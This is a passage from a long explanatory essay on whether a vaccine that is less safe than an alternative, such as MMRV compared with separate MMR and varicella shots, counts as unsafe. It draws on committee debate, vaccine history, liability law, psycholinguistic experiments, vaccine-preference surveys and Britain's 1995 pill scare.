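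How much risk is acceptable in a vaccine depends partly on how close the disease is. The hospital points out that more parents accepted MMR after the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in late 2014, and says that the vaccine's safety hadn't changed, only people's sense of the risk. But measles had come closer, so the vaccine had become more valuable to the parents' children, and it made sense to accept more risk for it.

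The limit on acceptable risk can change when something better becomes available. A new car without seat belts would have passed for safe in 1950, but nearly everyone would call it unsafe today. That limit changed only after legislators and drivers decided that belts were too cheap and useful to leave out. A safer vaccine may likewise give people a reason to tighten the limit, but the other vaccine doesn't become unsafe unless they tighten it enough to rule that vaccine out.

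A safer alternative can make a vaccine the second choice, but its mere existence does not make that vaccine unsafe. If it did, MMRV would become safe whenever a clinic ran out of the separate shots and unsafe again when they were restocked. Parents whose toddlers had MMRV last year would have reason for alarm when a better vaccine came out, although nothing about their children had changed.

### Polio and rotavirus

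The United States has dropped vaccines for both kinds of reason. For more than three decades, American doctors mainly used oral polio vaccine, which contains weakened live viruses. Very rarely, those viruses cause paralysis in a vaccinated child or someone close to them. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and can't cause polio. Doctors preferred the oral one anyway because it was cheap, needed no needle and gave better protection in the gut, where poliovirus multiplies, which helped stop the virus from spreading.

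While polio was still a threat in the United States, the needless-risk argument failed at its first step, because the safer injected vaccine didn't protect in all the same ways as the oral one. Once polio had stopped spreading in the country, protection in the gut mattered much less, and the few paralytic cases that American children still caught at home came from the oral vaccine. By 2000 the country had switched entirely to the injected vaccine.

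If the injected vaccine had not been available, American doctors in 2000 would almost certainly have kept giving the oral one. Polio was still circulating abroad, and one infected traveler could have brought it back. Health workers in other countries were giving the same oral vaccine to enormous numbers of children. The oral vaccine had become the worse choice for American children, but it was not too dangerous to use.

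That answer may change. Where few children are vaccinated, the weakened virus can pass from child to child and regain its power to paralyze, and health agencies plan to stop using the current oral vaccines once they have eradicated the wild virus. If polio were gone, routine doses of oral vaccine would put live poliovirus back into circulation to prevent a disease that no longer existed. The oral vaccine would then fail the test even if there were no injected vaccine to compare it with.

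RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. Within about a year of the vaccine's launch, doctors had reported cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and may need surgery. In 1999, the CDC stopped recommending RotaShield and the manufacturer withdrew it. The United States had no other rotavirus vaccine until 2006, so officials were comparing RotaShield with no vaccine, not with a safer one, and they chose no vaccine.

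That was a threshold judgment about American infants. Few of them died of rotavirus, since most who fell seriously ill could get fluids in a hospital. In poorer countries the disease killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and RotaShield would probably have prevented far more deaths there than it caused. Some people argued at the time for using it in those countries, but the American withdrawal effectively ended its prospects everywhere. Under FDA's definition, safety depends partly on the recipient's condition, which would support treating the two groups of infants differently. Some researchers came to think the early estimates had exaggerated the risk, which would weaken the case for the withdrawal even in the United States.

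The vaccines that replaced RotaShield also appear to carry a small risk of intussusception. American officials recommend them anyway, so they accept some risk of this harm.

### Whether to drop MMRV for toddlers

Levi made a brief version of the needless-risk argument for separate shots, assuming that just as many children would get them. Levi cited the added adverse events with MMRV and the smaller amount of vaccine virus in the separate shots. Nobody on the committee disputed that the two options protect equally well, though the evidence for this is indirect. Researchers found similar antibody responses in trials, but the four diseases are too rare among American children to measure protection directly.

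The dispute was about whether parents accept both options equally and whether separate shots have their own drawback. Meissner argued that combination vaccines help children complete their shots by reducing the number of injections, and that separating the doses could lower compliance. Rick Haupt of Merck, which sells the combined vaccine, said the same. Judith Shlay, a physician with experience of a large immunization program in Denver, estimated that a child may get up to seven vaccines at the 12-month visit and said some parents want fewer needles. Levi replied that a safer option probably increases trust. CDC had no data to settle the point.

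A rough calculation shows what a study would need to find. If 10,000 toddlers got MMR+V instead of MMRV, about four fewer would have a febrile seizure. If all four of those families would otherwise have stopped vaccinating, siblings included, the switch might keep eight or ten children from missing vaccines. But if one parent in a hundred refused the second injection, 100 children would miss a vaccine, and if one in a thousand did, ten would.

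So even slight resistance to the extra injection would match the effect of the seizures on the families who went through them. Levi would be right about coverage only if the seizures also put off other people, a possibility Kulldorff raised by asking about the family's wider circle. Milhoan said that families in his practice who have been through a febrile seizure are often hesitant about the next vaccine, but he didn't say how many refuse it. Levi pointed out that researchers could use existing records to check which children had their later shots after a febrile seizure, but Kulldorff knew of nobody who had done so.

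Whether lower coverage outweighs the seizures avoided depends on which vaccine the child misses. In the early 1990s, before the chickenpox vaccine, the disease put 10,500 to 13,500 Americans in the hospital each year. About 4 million children were born annually and nearly all of them caught it, so roughly one person in 300 to 400 was hospitalized at some point. At that rate, 100 children without the chickenpox shot would have about a third of one hospital stay between them. The four seizures avoided would have led to about a quarter of one, if 6% of cases led to hospitalization, as they did after MMRV in the Datalink study. Chickenpox is now far rarer, so by this crude count, toddlers as a group could lose somewhat more than 1% of their chickenpox coverage and still have fewer hospital stays. The result would be quite different if the missed vaccine were MMR during a measles outbreak.

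MMRV's remaining advantage is that the child gets one fewer injection. There is about one extra seizure for every 2,300 toddlers spared an injection. A parent may think this a terrible trade, but the added risk does come with a benefit. Hansson has criticized attempts to weigh risks against each other without considering their accompanying benefits, according to KTH's *New article* (2017). The rule "choose whichever appears safer" leaves out benefits in this way. It gives the right answer when the benefits are equal but doesn't take into account whether they are.

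Arjun Srinivasan of the CDC concluded that parents should decide, calling choice an important ethical principle when the answer depends on a family's values. Meissner agreed, saying that parents who worry about seizures could choose two shots and those who want fewer needles could choose one. Around the time of the 2009 advice, the American Academy of Pediatrics had expressed no preference between the two options for the first dose.

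This argument depends on clinics explaining the choice to parents. Milhoan said that informed consent is often incomplete in busy practices, and Griffin, speaking as a mother, recalled being expected to read the handout alone. Shlay replied that staff in the Denver program go through the forms with families before vaccinating. CDC's Sara Oliver took the fact that 85% of toddlers get separate shots as a sign that doctors and parents are talking. Kulldorff credited pediatricians and nurses for the same figure, which suggests that staff may be making much of the choice. If many parents never hear about the seizures, keeping MMRV on the list protects a choice that few of them knowingly make. Better counseling would address that problem, while dropping MMRV would take the choice away from the parents who do make it.

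Neither side's case depends on MMRV being unsafe. If the separate shots were unavailable, the choice would be between giving toddlers MMRV, with about 7 extra febrile seizures per 10,000, and leaving them unprotected against four diseases. The minutes don't record anyone asking the majority about this choice. But the majority recommended MMR+V, which carries about 40% of the same extra risk, and Kulldorff called protection against the four diseases critical. A member who feared unknown long-term damage from vaccine seizures might still refuse MMRV, but would have to explain why the smaller number of seizures after MMR+V was tolerable.

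Pebsworth, who voted for the motion, asked before the vote whether its wording would stop doctors from giving MMRV to certain patients. Kulldorff answered that FDA decides which vaccines doctors may use and that the committee only makes recommendations. The motion did not change MMRV's license. An advisory committee can recommend other vaccines over a licensed one without ending its use, as ACIP did with Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021.

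### A safer design in court

In American product liability law, a safer alternative can help make a product defective. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, publishes "restatements" that summarize the law and influence courts. Under its third restatement of product liability law, the plaintiff in most design cases must show that a safer, reasonable alternative design was available when the product was sold. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, this requirement is by far the restatement's most controversial provision.

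Suppose a space heater tips over and starts a fire that a one-dollar shutoff switch would have prevented. A jury might well find the heater defective. The same heater could pass the removal test, because a family in a freezing house with no other heater might sensibly use it with care. These verdicts are compatible because the jury is deciding whether the manufacturer should pay for an injury that a reasonable change would have prevented, while the family is deciding whether the heater is better than the cold. Even in court, showing that a safer alternative existed isn't enough. The alternative must also be reasonable, and the lack of it must leave the product not reasonably safe.

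The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) treats prescription drugs separately. As *Drug Designs Are Different* explains, it considers a drug defective in design only if doctors would not prescribe it for any class of patients. *A Brief Response to Drug Design Liability* (Schwartz and Unni, 2015) would let a court treat one approved drug as the safer alternative to another only when the other offers no added benefit to any subset of patients. MMRV would easily pass if that rule applied to it, because doctors generally prefer it for five-year-olds and some toddlers' parents value the single injection.

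The legal scholar George Conk objects that the rule would protect a manufacturer even if a different design would have spared patients an unnecessary risk. His example is the blood products that infected patients with hepatitis C in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Defenders of the rule reply that courts would otherwise take a drug away from patients who need it in order to protect others from doctors who prescribe it carelessly. As in the dispute over MMRV, one side worries about avoidable harm and the other about patients losing an option that suits them.

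Vaccines also have their own law, and the legal phrase "unavoidably unsafe" sounds much worse than it is. The previous restatement used it in 1965 for useful products that nobody knows how to make safe. The passage, quoted by the drug liability blogger Bexis, says that a seller who prepares such a product properly and gives proper warnings isn't strictly liable for supplying something useful "attended with a known but apparently reasonable risk". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had serious side effects but was well worth giving because rabies is almost always fatal.

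In the phrase "unavoidably unsafe", "unsafe" has the absolute meaning, "not free of harm", and "unavoidably" means that no one yet knows how to remove the harm. The phrase describes products that people ought to keep using. It would not cover a vaccine too dangerous to use, because that vaccine's risk would not be reasonable.

Confusion about the phrase "unavoidably unsafe" grew out of *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*. Hannah Bruesewitz developed seizures as a baby after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and her parents argued that Wyeth should have sold a safer design. A 1986 law protected manufacturers from lawsuits over "unavoidable" side effects if the vaccine was properly made and came with proper warnings. The court had to decide whether a side effect is unavoidable when a different vaccine would not have caused it.

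The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) ruled for Wyeth, in an opinion by Antonin Scalia. The majority asked whether the harm was unavoidable "with respect to a particular design" (quoted in Simpson Thacher's *Report From Washington*, 2011). SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains the majority's reasoning that if courts could consider other designs, any side effect could have been avoided by a vaccine without the harmful element, and the word "unavoidable" would have no effect. The majority also saw the law as a bargain in which manufacturers fund a program that compensates people injured by vaccines, without the cost of a full lawsuit, and in exchange avoid suits over design. Federal agencies, rather than juries, are supposed to push for better vaccines.

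Sonia Sotomayor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. According to *The Appellate Corner*, they read "unavoidable" in line with the 1965 phrase, counting a side effect as unavoidable only if every similarly effective design also had it. The dissent's test therefore compares vaccines, much as the needless-risk argument does, while the majority's test considers one vaccine by itself. Neither the majority nor the dissenters had to decide whether the Bruesewitz child's vaccine was too dangerous to use.

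People who cite the case as a ruling that vaccines are "unavoidably unsafe" misread both the ruling and the phrase. The majority refused to read the 1965 phrase into the law because courts had given a special meaning to "unavoidably unsafe products" and not to the word "unavoidable" alone. Even if the phrase had applied, it would have classed vaccines as products worth having despite their risks. If a toddler has a seizure after MMRV, the ruling bars the parents from suing Merck for failing to design a vaccine as safe as MMR+V, but they can still apply to the compensation program.

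## Why people hear "less safe" as "unsafe"

Most people who decide that MMRV is unsafe probably do so as soon as they hear that another vaccine is safer, without working through the argument from needless risk. Linguists and psychologists have studied how people draw conclusions from comparisons, though mostly comparisons of heights, hair color and salaries rather than vaccines.

### The detective's report

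In *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types*, Brasoveanu and Rett (2017) asked students to judge an imaginary police chief's reasoning. In one item, a detective reports that Maria is taller than Sophie, and the chief concludes that Maria is tall. In another version, the chief concludes from the same report that Sophie is tall. Students rated each conclusion from −2 (not justified at all) to 2 (strongly justified).

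Each student rated 64 such items, mixed with 67 unrelated ones. The analysis covered 42 students who judged adjectives like "tall" and "expensive", whose standard depends on context, and 48 who judged adjectives like "full" and "straight", whose scale has an endpoint. Both groups responded to comparisons similarly. Students accepted "X is taller than Y, so X is tall" as at least somewhat justified in about 40% of answers, and "so Y is tall" in under 20%. Results for opposites, such as "X is shorter than Y, so X is short", were not clearly different.

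"Safe" was not among the adjectives in these experiments. It appears only as a noun, in an item about cracking safes. If it behaves like the others, the results would translate to vaccines roughly as follows:

| What people hear | What they might conclude | Share likely to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| "MMR+V is safer than MMRV" | MMR+V is safe | About 40% |
| "MMR+V is safer than MMRV" | MMRV is safe | Under 20% |
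| "MMRV is riskier than MMR+V" | MMRV is risky | About 40% |
| "MMRV is riskier than MMR+V" | MMR+V is risky | Under 20% |

If "safe" and "risky" mean below and above an acceptable limit, none of the four conclusions follows from the ranking. The third row is closest to the misreading and suggests that a large minority of people infer "risky" from "riskier". The conclusion in the first row is just as unjustified, though people are less likely to object to it. A comparison can make the preferred vaccine sound safe when nobody has shown that it is.

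Even if fewer than one person in five accepts that MMRV is safe, as in the second row, the rest may not think it is unsafe. A ranking alone doesn't show that MMRV is safe, so people are right not to conclude that it is. A student who rejected "so Sophie is tall" may have thought that Sophie was short, or that the report didn't settle the matter. The experiment can't distinguish these students because the chief never concluded that Sophie was short, so it didn't test the step from "A is safer than B" to "B is unsafe."

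Even the third row is uncertain. In 1970 the psychologist Giovanni Flores d'Arcais found the same lopsided pattern only with positive words such as "taller". If that is right, "riskier" might not lead people to "risky" so readily. In a pilot study, Brasoveanu and Rett also found that the two words in pairs like "clean" and "dirty" behaved differently, and Rotstein and Winter classify "safe" and "dangerous" as the same kind of pair.

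Brasoveanu and Rett suspected that the students understood "taller" but were supplying a standard that the detective had left out. "Tall" needs a standard, and the only one available was Sophie's height. People do this in ordinary conversation. Someone who asks for "the tall one" of several glasses gets the tallest, even if all of them are short. A parent who asks a nurse for "the safe one" could likewise mean the safer of two vaccines. But if "safe" works like "empty", the parent would also be assuming that one of the vaccines really is safe, just as "the empty one" makes sense only if one of the glasses really is empty.

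In a third experiment, with 43 other students, the detective said that Maria is taller than Sophie and Sophie is taller than Joe. Students accepted "Maria is tall" much more readily than "Sophie is tall". They accepted "Sophie is tall" no more readily than when the detective said that all three were equally tall. If the word "taller" alone led students to infer that its subject is tall, they should have accepted the conclusions about Maria and Sophie about equally.

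For vaccines, this suggests that the number of things compared matters. "Measles is riskier than MMRV, and MMRV is riskier than MMR+V" puts MMRV in the middle, like Sophie, so people should be less likely to call it risky than if they had heard only the second comparison. This prediction comes from judgments about height and weight, and Brasoveanu and Rett did not test it on safety.

If they are right about the missing standard, the misreading can start with a harmless remark. A parent who has just heard the two vaccines ranked may say "MMRV is risky" and mean "the riskier of the two". A friend who hears only that remark doesn't know about the comparison, and will probably think MMRV is risky by the usual standards for vaccines.

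### Children who lose the comparison

Children make a cruder mistake. In a puzzle from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, retold by Brasoveanu and Rett, Edith is fairer than Suzanne and darker than Lili, and the child must say who has the darkest hair. The answer is Suzanne, but children picked Lili. In Piaget's account, the child takes each comparison to mean that both girls belong to the same group, so Edith and Suzanne must both be fair, and Edith and Lili must both be dark. That makes Lili dark and Suzanne fair, with Edith in between.

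Adults who misread a safety ranking take one vaccine to be safe and the other unsafe, whereas Piaget's children put both girls in the same group. A child reasoning this way would conclude from "MMR+V is safer than MMRV" that both vaccines are safe, and from "MMRV is riskier than MMR+V" that both are risky. Both errors drop the comparison and leave only the labels.

The psychologist Margaret Donaldson told children that Dick is shorter than Tom and taller than John, and asked which of the three boys was tallest. Many decided that there were two Dicks, a tall one and a short one, rather than give up either label. This kind of mistake made up about 70% of the errors in her 1963 study. Similarly, an adult who hears that MMRV is riskier than MMR+V and labels it "unsafe" may have trouble accepting that it is far safer than measles.

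Knowing about the things being compared seems to protect people from this mistake. In 1977 the psychologist E. Tory Higgins asked people whether sentences such as "A feather is heavier than a snowflake" sounded right, and found no difference between the first and second items in a comparison. People already know that feathers are light, so the word "heavier" doesn't persuade them otherwise. Brasoveanu and Rett attribute the result to the test, which let people use what they knew about the world. Comparisons of vaccines may mislead people more easily, because few parents know how common febrile seizures are with or without vaccination.

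### Why would anyone mention it?

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker has a reason for saying something and work out what that reason is. A parent who hears that a federal committee voted on the difference between two vaccines, but doesn't hear the figures, may assume that experts wouldn't spend a day on a trivial difference and conclude that the difference is large.

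Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tested this habit in 1991 with a well-known puzzle in which people read a short personality sketch and estimate how likely the man described is to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Participants relied heavily on the sketch when the researchers said a psychologist had written it. They relied on it much less when the researchers said a computer had assembled the same words at random, so that nobody had chosen them.

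The same effect may have influenced the police chief experiments. Brasoveanu and Rett note that presenting each sentence as one person's report to another could encourage students to read more into it than it says. A detective who reports that Maria is taller than Sophie presumably thinks Maria's height matters. Some of the students who accepted "Maria is tall" may have been responding to the detective's likely reason for mentioning her height as well as to the meaning of "taller".

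The assumption that a stated difference must be relevant explains why people exaggerate the difference, but it is a weaker explanation for why they conclude "unsafe". Listeners are right to assume that the difference mattered to the committee, since a majority thought it important enough to change the advice. But it mattered for choosing between two vaccines, and a difference can matter for that choice even when both vaccines are well within any reasonable limit. Schwarz's puzzle also did not involve risk, so it shows that people rely on relevance but not how much this leads them to conclude "unsafe".

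### Judging one option or two

Hearing about two vaccines together may also change how people see each one. In the 1990s the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people can value the same option differently when they see it alone and when they see it beside another. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated one of Hsee's experiments as part of a study of 896 Americans.

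Participants imagined that they owned a consulting firm and set salaries for computer programmers. One candidate had completed 70 relevant coding projects and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had completed 10 projects and had an average of 4.9. Some participants saw only one candidate, and others saw both side by side. Wong and Feldman, following Hsee, expected people who saw both to give more weight to experience, and less to grades, than people who saw only one, and their results supported this.

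Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. A grade of 4.9 out of 5 is obviously good, but most people can't tell whether ten coding projects is a lot until they see that someone else has done seventy. Similarly, a rate of 8.5 febrile seizures per 10,000 toddlers is a small number that means little to most parents on its own, but it is about twice as high as 4.2. MMRV's main advantage, a single injection, is easy to appreciate without comparison, so MMRV might look good alone and worse beside MMR+V.

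This would explain why a ranking lowers people's opinion of a vaccine, but people can think less of a vaccine without judging it unsafe. The comparison might instead make MMR+V look especially good while leaving the rating of MMRV unchanged. Some of the change is also a correction, because a parent who sees both numbers is better informed than one who sees only the first. Salaries have no natural cutoff like the one between "safe" and "unsafe", so the experiment could not show anyone crossing it.

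### The attraction of no risk at all

People tend to value eliminating a risk more than reducing a larger risk by the same amount. In one experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants considered an imaginary vaccine that halved the chance of catching a disease. They liked it less when it was described as effective in half of all cases than when it was described as completely effective against one of two equally common strains. The overall benefit was the same, but in the second description protection against one strain was certain.

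MMR+V also causes some febrile seizures, but a figure for the extra seizures after MMRV leaves these out because it uses MMR+V as the baseline. A parent who is drawn to zero risk will be drawn to MMR+V, and may think that only MMRV causes seizures.

In a 1987 study of household chemicals, the economists Viscusi, Magat and Huber found that most shoppers would not accept a slightly more hazardous version of a product at any discount. The mothers in Kirkland and New York who refused any risk beyond that of MMR+V reacted similarly. Both groups seem to treat the risk they are used to, or the lowest one available, as if it were zero.

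However, both experiments measured what people liked or would pay for. A shopper can insist on the less hazardous cleaner while agreeing that the other one is safe enough for other people. A preference for zero risk can explain why someone refuses MMRV, but not why they would call it unsafe.

### Remembering the gist

Valerie Reyna, a psychologist who studies medical decisions, argues that people store separate memories of the exact wording of what they read, including the numbers, and of the gist, a rough sense of what it meant. People rely mostly on the gist and forget the numbers sooner. A parent who reads the seizure rates for both vaccines may remember a week later only that one has some risk and the other has less.

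Reyna's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle about an outbreak. People choose between a program that will certainly save some of those at risk and one that might save everyone or nobody, and most prefer the certain program. When Reyna and colleagues removed the words stating that nobody might be saved, which readers could still infer from the rest, the preference largely disappeared. They concluded that people had been comparing "some saved" with "perhaps none saved" and had paid little attention to the numbers.

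The theory predicts the misreading only for some people. Reyna holds that people use the simplest gist that separates the options. Someone who knows that both MMRV and MMR+V can lead to seizures can't separate them with "some risk" and "no risk", so this person should fall back on "more risk" and "less risk", which is accurate. Someone who has heard about seizures only in connection with MMRV is more likely to remember "seizures" and "no seizures". If so, people misread the ranking because they don't know that MMR+V can also lead to seizures.

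In Reyna's experiments, people also choose between gambles rather than judge whether something is safe. It is hard to predict which gist a reader will take from a passage, so the theory can be easier to apply after the results are known.

### How people choose between vaccines

Researchers have run many experiments on how people choose vaccines, but most were not designed to detect whether people mistake "less safe" for "unsafe". The researchers describe hypothetical vaccines that differ in features such as effectiveness and price, and record which ones people pick. The review *Vaccine preferences driving vaccine-decision making of different target groups* reports that effectiveness and risk were the features researchers used most often in studies of people deciding about their own vaccination. In such experiments, researchers set the risk of each vaccine but usually don't ask participants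 how safe the one they turned down seemed.

*COVID-19 Vaccine Preferences in General Populations* (Salisbury, Lazarus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,000 adults in Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2023. One of the researchers worked for Novavax, which makes a COVID-19 vaccine. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical vaccines, once with the option to refuse both and once without. Protection against severe disease influenced their choices most, with a weight of 34.8% among people who were fully vaccinated and 30.6% among those who were not.

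Common side effects, such as a sore arm or fever, counted for more than serious ones, which in this survey meant inflammation of the heart or the tissue around it. Among people at ordinary risk from COVID-19, the weights were 20.5% for common side effects and 7.5% for serious ones. The weights depend on the range of risks in the experiment, so a feature that varies little between the vaccines can have little effect on the choice, however frightening it is. The result therefore does not mean that people fear a sore arm more than heart inflammation.

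The same caution applies to *Prediction of factors influencing adults' likelihood of accepting any COVID-19 vaccination* (Raj, Mani and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, 8,759 adults in India chose between two vaccines or neither. The risk of a serious side effect was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, a hundredfold relative difference but only about one extra case per 100,000 people. Effectiveness accounted for 54.2% of the weight in people's choices and duration of protection for 20.6%. Side effects of both kinds, number of injections, price and country of origin together made up the remaining quarter or so.

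Choices like these can't show whether people misread a ranking. A participant who picks vaccine A over vaccine B might gladly take B if A ran out, or might never accept it. Choosing "neither" is more informative, but it rejects both vaccines at once.

Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination*, avoided this problem by showing 1,096 Americans seven hypothetical vaccines one at a time and asking whether they would take each one or go unvaccinated, which is closer to a threshold claim. Participants accepted 58% of the vaccines. Neither the manufacturer's name nor raising the chance of minor side effects from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 made a difference, but raising it to 1 in 2 cut acceptance by about five percentage points. Since nobody saw two vaccines together, the study can't show how a comparison would have affected their answers.

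People can still give side effects a lot of weight when they judge vaccines one at a time. In *Influenza Vaccination Preferences Among Adults Aged 60 Years and Older in Beijing*, cutting the perceived risk of mild side effects from 20% to 5% raised the modeled chance of vaccination by about 20 percentage points. That was four times the effect Kreps and colleagues found for a larger cut, from 50% to 10%, though the two studies differ in country, age group, disease and method.

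In a German survey, many people rejected the lower-ranked option. *Repeated information of benefits reduces COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy* reports that 54% of participants preferred the mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna to the vector vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which use a harmless virus to deliver genetic instructions. Another 2% preferred the vector vaccines, and 44% were indifferent. On a seven-point scale, 49% gave vector vaccines scores low enough to mean they did not intend to take one, and 21% gave mRNA vaccines equally low scores.

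At least 28% of participants, the difference between those two shares, must therefore have rejected the vector vaccines without rejecting the mRNA ones. If the stated preferences come from the same scores, that is more than half of everyone who preferred mRNA. These people did more than rank the vector vaccines second, but the ranking may not be why they rejected them. They could have had separate reasons, such as reports of rare blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine. They also may not have thought the vector vaccines unsafe, since someone who expects to get the better vaccine next week can sensibly decline the other today.

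Other people rank vaccines and still call all of them safe. *A qualitative assessment of the adverse effects associated with COVID-19 vaccines* (Al-Bawab, Abu-Farha and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 vaccinated people in Jordan. Most said that COVID-19 vaccines were safe, and 14 said that the vaccines differed in efficacy and adverse reactions. Even if "most" means only 11, at least five people must have held both views. One participant considered Pfizer the best company and chose its vaccine for reassurance. The study shows that people can avoid the misreading, but its sample is too small to estimate how often they do, and everyone in it had already accepted a vaccine.

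*Vaccine preferences and their role for vaccine confidence and uptake* (Landicho, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 interview and focus-group studies, found that preferences often depended on how good and how safe a vaccine seemed, which people sometimes judged by its brand or country of origin. It also cites evidence that ignoring these preferences can undermine trust in a vaccination program, even when the vaccines are free and easy to get. People offered their second choice may feel they are being treated as less important and refuse it for that reason, without any belief about its risk.

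### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how safe a vaccine seems to people who see it alone and to people who see it beside another vaccine. Raj and colleagues published in December 2025, but collected their data in 2021 and recorded people's choices. Landicho and colleagues published in 2026, but reviewed studies from 2023 and earlier.

The closest studies are about efficacy rather than safety. *Communication about vaccine efficacy and COVID-19 vaccine choice* asked Americans to choose between two hypothetical vaccines and varied how each one's efficacy was described, but everyone saw both vaccines. In *Efficacy information influences intention to take COVID‐19 vaccine*, some participants read only about the COVID-19 vaccine and others also read about the flu vaccine. Those who learned that the flu vaccine was 40% effective rated its efficacy at 5.12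 on average, compared with 5.15 among those who had read nothing about it. People may already have had firm opinions about the flu vaccine. If so, comparisons would probably affect views of well-known vaccines less than views of vaccines like MMRV, which many parents first hear of in a comparison.

*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, a trial with 8,998 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, asked participants to rate a vaccine from 1 (extremely unsafe) to 10 (extremely safe). Researchers could use the same scale to test how a comparison affects ratings. They could give one group the seizure rate after MMRV and another group the rates after both MMRV and MMR+V, then ask both groups to rate MMRV. With about 400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually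 considered small.

The misreading would show up as a larger share of people giving a rating of 5 or below, on the unsafe half of the scale, when they saw both vaccines. A lower average wouldn't be enough to show it, because a drop from 8 to 7 might mean only that people had taken in the ranking, which would be reasonable. A third group could read about measles as well. If Brasoveanu and Rett are right that people take their standard from whatever is being compared, fewer people in that group should call MMRV unsafe, even though they would have read the same seizure rates.

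## What followed when product comparisons became news

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but officials have several times told a whole country that one product was safer than another, and researchers have measured what people did next. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because people may also have reacted to alarming headlines, disagreements among experts, or doctors who knew less than had been reported on the radio.

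### Britain's pill warning of October 1995

On October 18, 1995, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government on drug risks, wrote to doctors about seven brands of contraceptive pill. These "third-generation" pills contained a newer hormone, either desogestrel or gestodene. Three studies, not yet published, had compared them with older "second-generation" pills. The committee concluded that the newer pills carried about twice the risk of venous thromboembolism, in which a clot forms in a vein and may travel to the lungs.

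Barnett and Breakwell (2003) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk and the Hazard Sequence* that the committee didn't mention how high either risk was. The figures usually quoted come from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who puts the risk at 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones in *Making sense of health statistics* (2009). Barnett and Breakwell give 15 and 30 in 100,000 a year, and Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, give 3 and 6 in 20,000. These rates are almost the same, but a reader who met "6 in 20,000" and "2 in 7,000" in separate articles might not notice.

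The British medicines regulator later raised its estimates of clot risk in *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), and attributed the increase to better diagnosis and reporting and to rising obesity.

| Clots per 10,000 women | Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer | Regulator, 2014 (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Not pregnant, no pill | 1 | 2 |
| Older pills | 1.5 | 5 to 7 |
| Newer pills | 3 | 9 to 12 |
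| Pregnant | 6 | not given |

On the first set of figures, a woman who gave up a newer pill to avoid a doubled clot risk, and became pregnant, then faced twice the clot risk she had on the pill.

The committee did not ban the newer pills but advised doctors to reserve them for women who couldn't tolerate other combined pills and were willing to accept the extra risk. It told all women to finish their current cycle. Four days after the news broke, the government's Chief Medical Officer repeated this advice in *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995), adding that the risks of all contraceptive pills were small and those of pregnancy were far higher.

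Many women heard the news before their doctors did. Reporters were asking for details by nine in the morning on October 19, and the story was on the national news at one, but many family doctors didn't get the letter until the next day or after the weekend. Women were also more ready to believe bad news about the pill because, earlier that year, newspapers had covered a planned lawsuit against one manufacturer and a television documentary had linked the pill to clots.

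### Who switched and who stopped

Most women who changed their pill use after the October 1995 pill scare switched brands. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (Martin, Hilton and Kerry, 1997) examined prescriptions at 100 general practices. Within six months, the share of pill users on newer pills fell from 53.4% to 18.1%, while the share on second-generation pills rose from 20.1% to 48.4%. The proportion of women aged 16 to 50 with a prescription for any pill fell by only 3.5%. Women on either type were no more likely to stop taking the pill altogether than in the same months a year earlier.

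Other sources describe something closer to a panic. The Independent reported a survey by BPAS, a charity that provides abortions, in which 41% of women stopped taking the pill immediately and 61% did not finish their course. If the charity surveyed its own patients, those shares would be far higher than among pill users in general, because women who stopped abruptly were more likely to become pregnant and need its services. According to Laurance (1997), in *Health*, a study from the Office for National Statistics suggested that about one in twenty pill users may have stopped.

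These findings are compatible. A woman who threw away her pills on October 19, saw her doctor in November and left with a prescription for an older brand would count as a switcher in Martin and colleagues' data, but she would have spent several weeks unprotected. Martin and colleagues recommended that, in any future scare, doctors warn women that the pill can fail if they don't switch correctly.

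Conceptions and abortions rose after the warning. Cooper (1997), in *Health*, gives 163,638 legal abortions in England and Wales in 1995 and 177,495 in 1996, after several years of decline. The rate among teenagers rose by nearly 16%, about double the rise among all women. The total number of abortions rose by about 13,900, close to the 13,000 extra abortions that Gigerenzer cites and the 13,600 in Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer. Subtracting one year's total from the next attributes the whole change to the warning. The statistics office's study instead compared the totals with the numbers it had expected, and estimated 10,000 extra abortions and 30,000 extra conceptions.

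The estimated cost of these abortions to the National Health Service also varies, from £4–6 million in Gigerenzer to £46 million in Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer. The second figure is probably a misprint of the first with the dash missing, since it implies a cost of more than £3,000 per abortion, compared with roughly £300 to £450 for the first.

*Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) provides the best evidence that the warning caused the increase. It compares the change between the months just before and just after October 1995 with the change over the same months a year earlier, to allow for seasonal variation. In the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6 to 7%. It finds no similar jump in the autumns of 1996 and 1997. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic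 status.

On these figures, only about a quarter of the extra conceptions ended in abortion. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put the share at more than half and took this as a sign that many of the extra pregnancies were unwanted. Del Bono and colleagues' lower estimate weakens that inference, although a pregnancy that ends in a birth may still have been unplanned.

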